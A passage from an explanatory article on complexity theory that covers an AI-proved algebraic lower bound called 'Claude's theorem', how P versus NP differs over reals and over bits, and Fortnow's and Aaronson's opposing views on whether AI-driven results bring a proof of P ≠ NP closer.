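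Near a typical solution, Newton's method can solve such equations for y as a power series in the entries of x. Each round doubles the degree up to which the series is correct. The permanent has degree n, so about log n rounds recover it. Together, these rounds form a polynomial-size circuit for the permanent, contradicting Claude's theorem. A full proof would also have to handle degenerate equations, such as y² = 0 in place of y = 0, where Newton's method can fail. The second level of the hierarchy needs a further argument.

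NP_ℝ ≠ PAR_ℝ doesn't settle whether P equals NP over the reals. It also doesn't carry over to bits, where the corresponding statement, NP ≠ PSPACE, remains open. (PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.) *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) explains that the answer to a P versus NP question depends on which operations a machine may use, even when the underlying numbers are the same. Baartse and Meer, in *Real Interactive Proofs for VPSPACE*, give an example of a difference between bits and reals. Parallel polynomial time and alternating polynomial time, which mixes "there is" with "for all", define the same class for bits but different classes over the reals.

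### How near is a proof of P ≠ NP?

Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it.

Fortnow has said throughout the autumn that a proof resolving P versus NP is far off. After OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, he wrote in *Open No More* (Fortnow 2026) that none of them brought the problem closer to a solution. He considers Claude's theorem a major step, but says it provides no technique that can handle the full power of computation. On 3 December he wrote in Computational Complexity that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

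His main reason is that a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, and researchers have no real way to understand what algorithms can do. They can't explain why neural networks work as well as they do, yet a proof would have to show that no efficient network, whatever its weights, can solve the 300-friends problem in general. He compares using language models on P versus NP to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon.

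A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. He pointed to the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than pyramid stacking. Mathematicians eventually proved it, though they had to rule out every possible denser arrangement. Claude's theorem supports his point, since it rules out every small arithmetic circuit. Fortnow's stronger argument is that no method exists for ruling out every small circuit in Boolean computation.

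On 24 November, Aaronson wrote that Claude's theorem had raised his confidence that P ≠ NP is true from 95% to 96%. It had been 97% before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. He said he had no idea when a proof might come, but the next day he wrote that he felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

OpenAI's new lower bounds that evening changed his mind. One was the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication. Another was that a Fourier transform of length N takes about N√(log N) linear gates to compute, which matches the best algorithm. Until then, complexity theorists had mostly found partial evidence on such questions, and now AI was answering them fully.

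These results are strong evidence about the pace of research but weaker evidence about P versus NP. All of them concern algebraic computation, where the allowed operations are additions and multiplications, or linear operations for the Fourier transform. None of them gives a lower bound for general Boolean circuits.

The role of diagonalization in Claude's proof is also only a weak reason for optimism about P versus NP. Researchers often study algorithms with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that P = NP with some oracles and P ≠ NP with others. A method that works equally well with every oracle, as plain diagonalization does, therefore can't settle P versus NP.

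A proof of P ≠ NP in the style of Claude's would also need to replace facts about how circuits add and multiply with facts about Boolean gates. Aaronson can't yet explain how the algebraic proofs avoid an algebraic version of the oracle barrier.

张 reports that Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, and that Gur considers the new tools powerful but wants to know how widely they apply.

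The missing method is a good reason to doubt that Claude's proof will extend to P versus NP, but it is weaker evidence of how long a new method will take to find. OpenAI's spectral point for matrix multiplication did what no earlier spectral point could. Fortnow has also underestimated AI before. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that he failed to imagine it would soon find proofs itself. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't find on its own.
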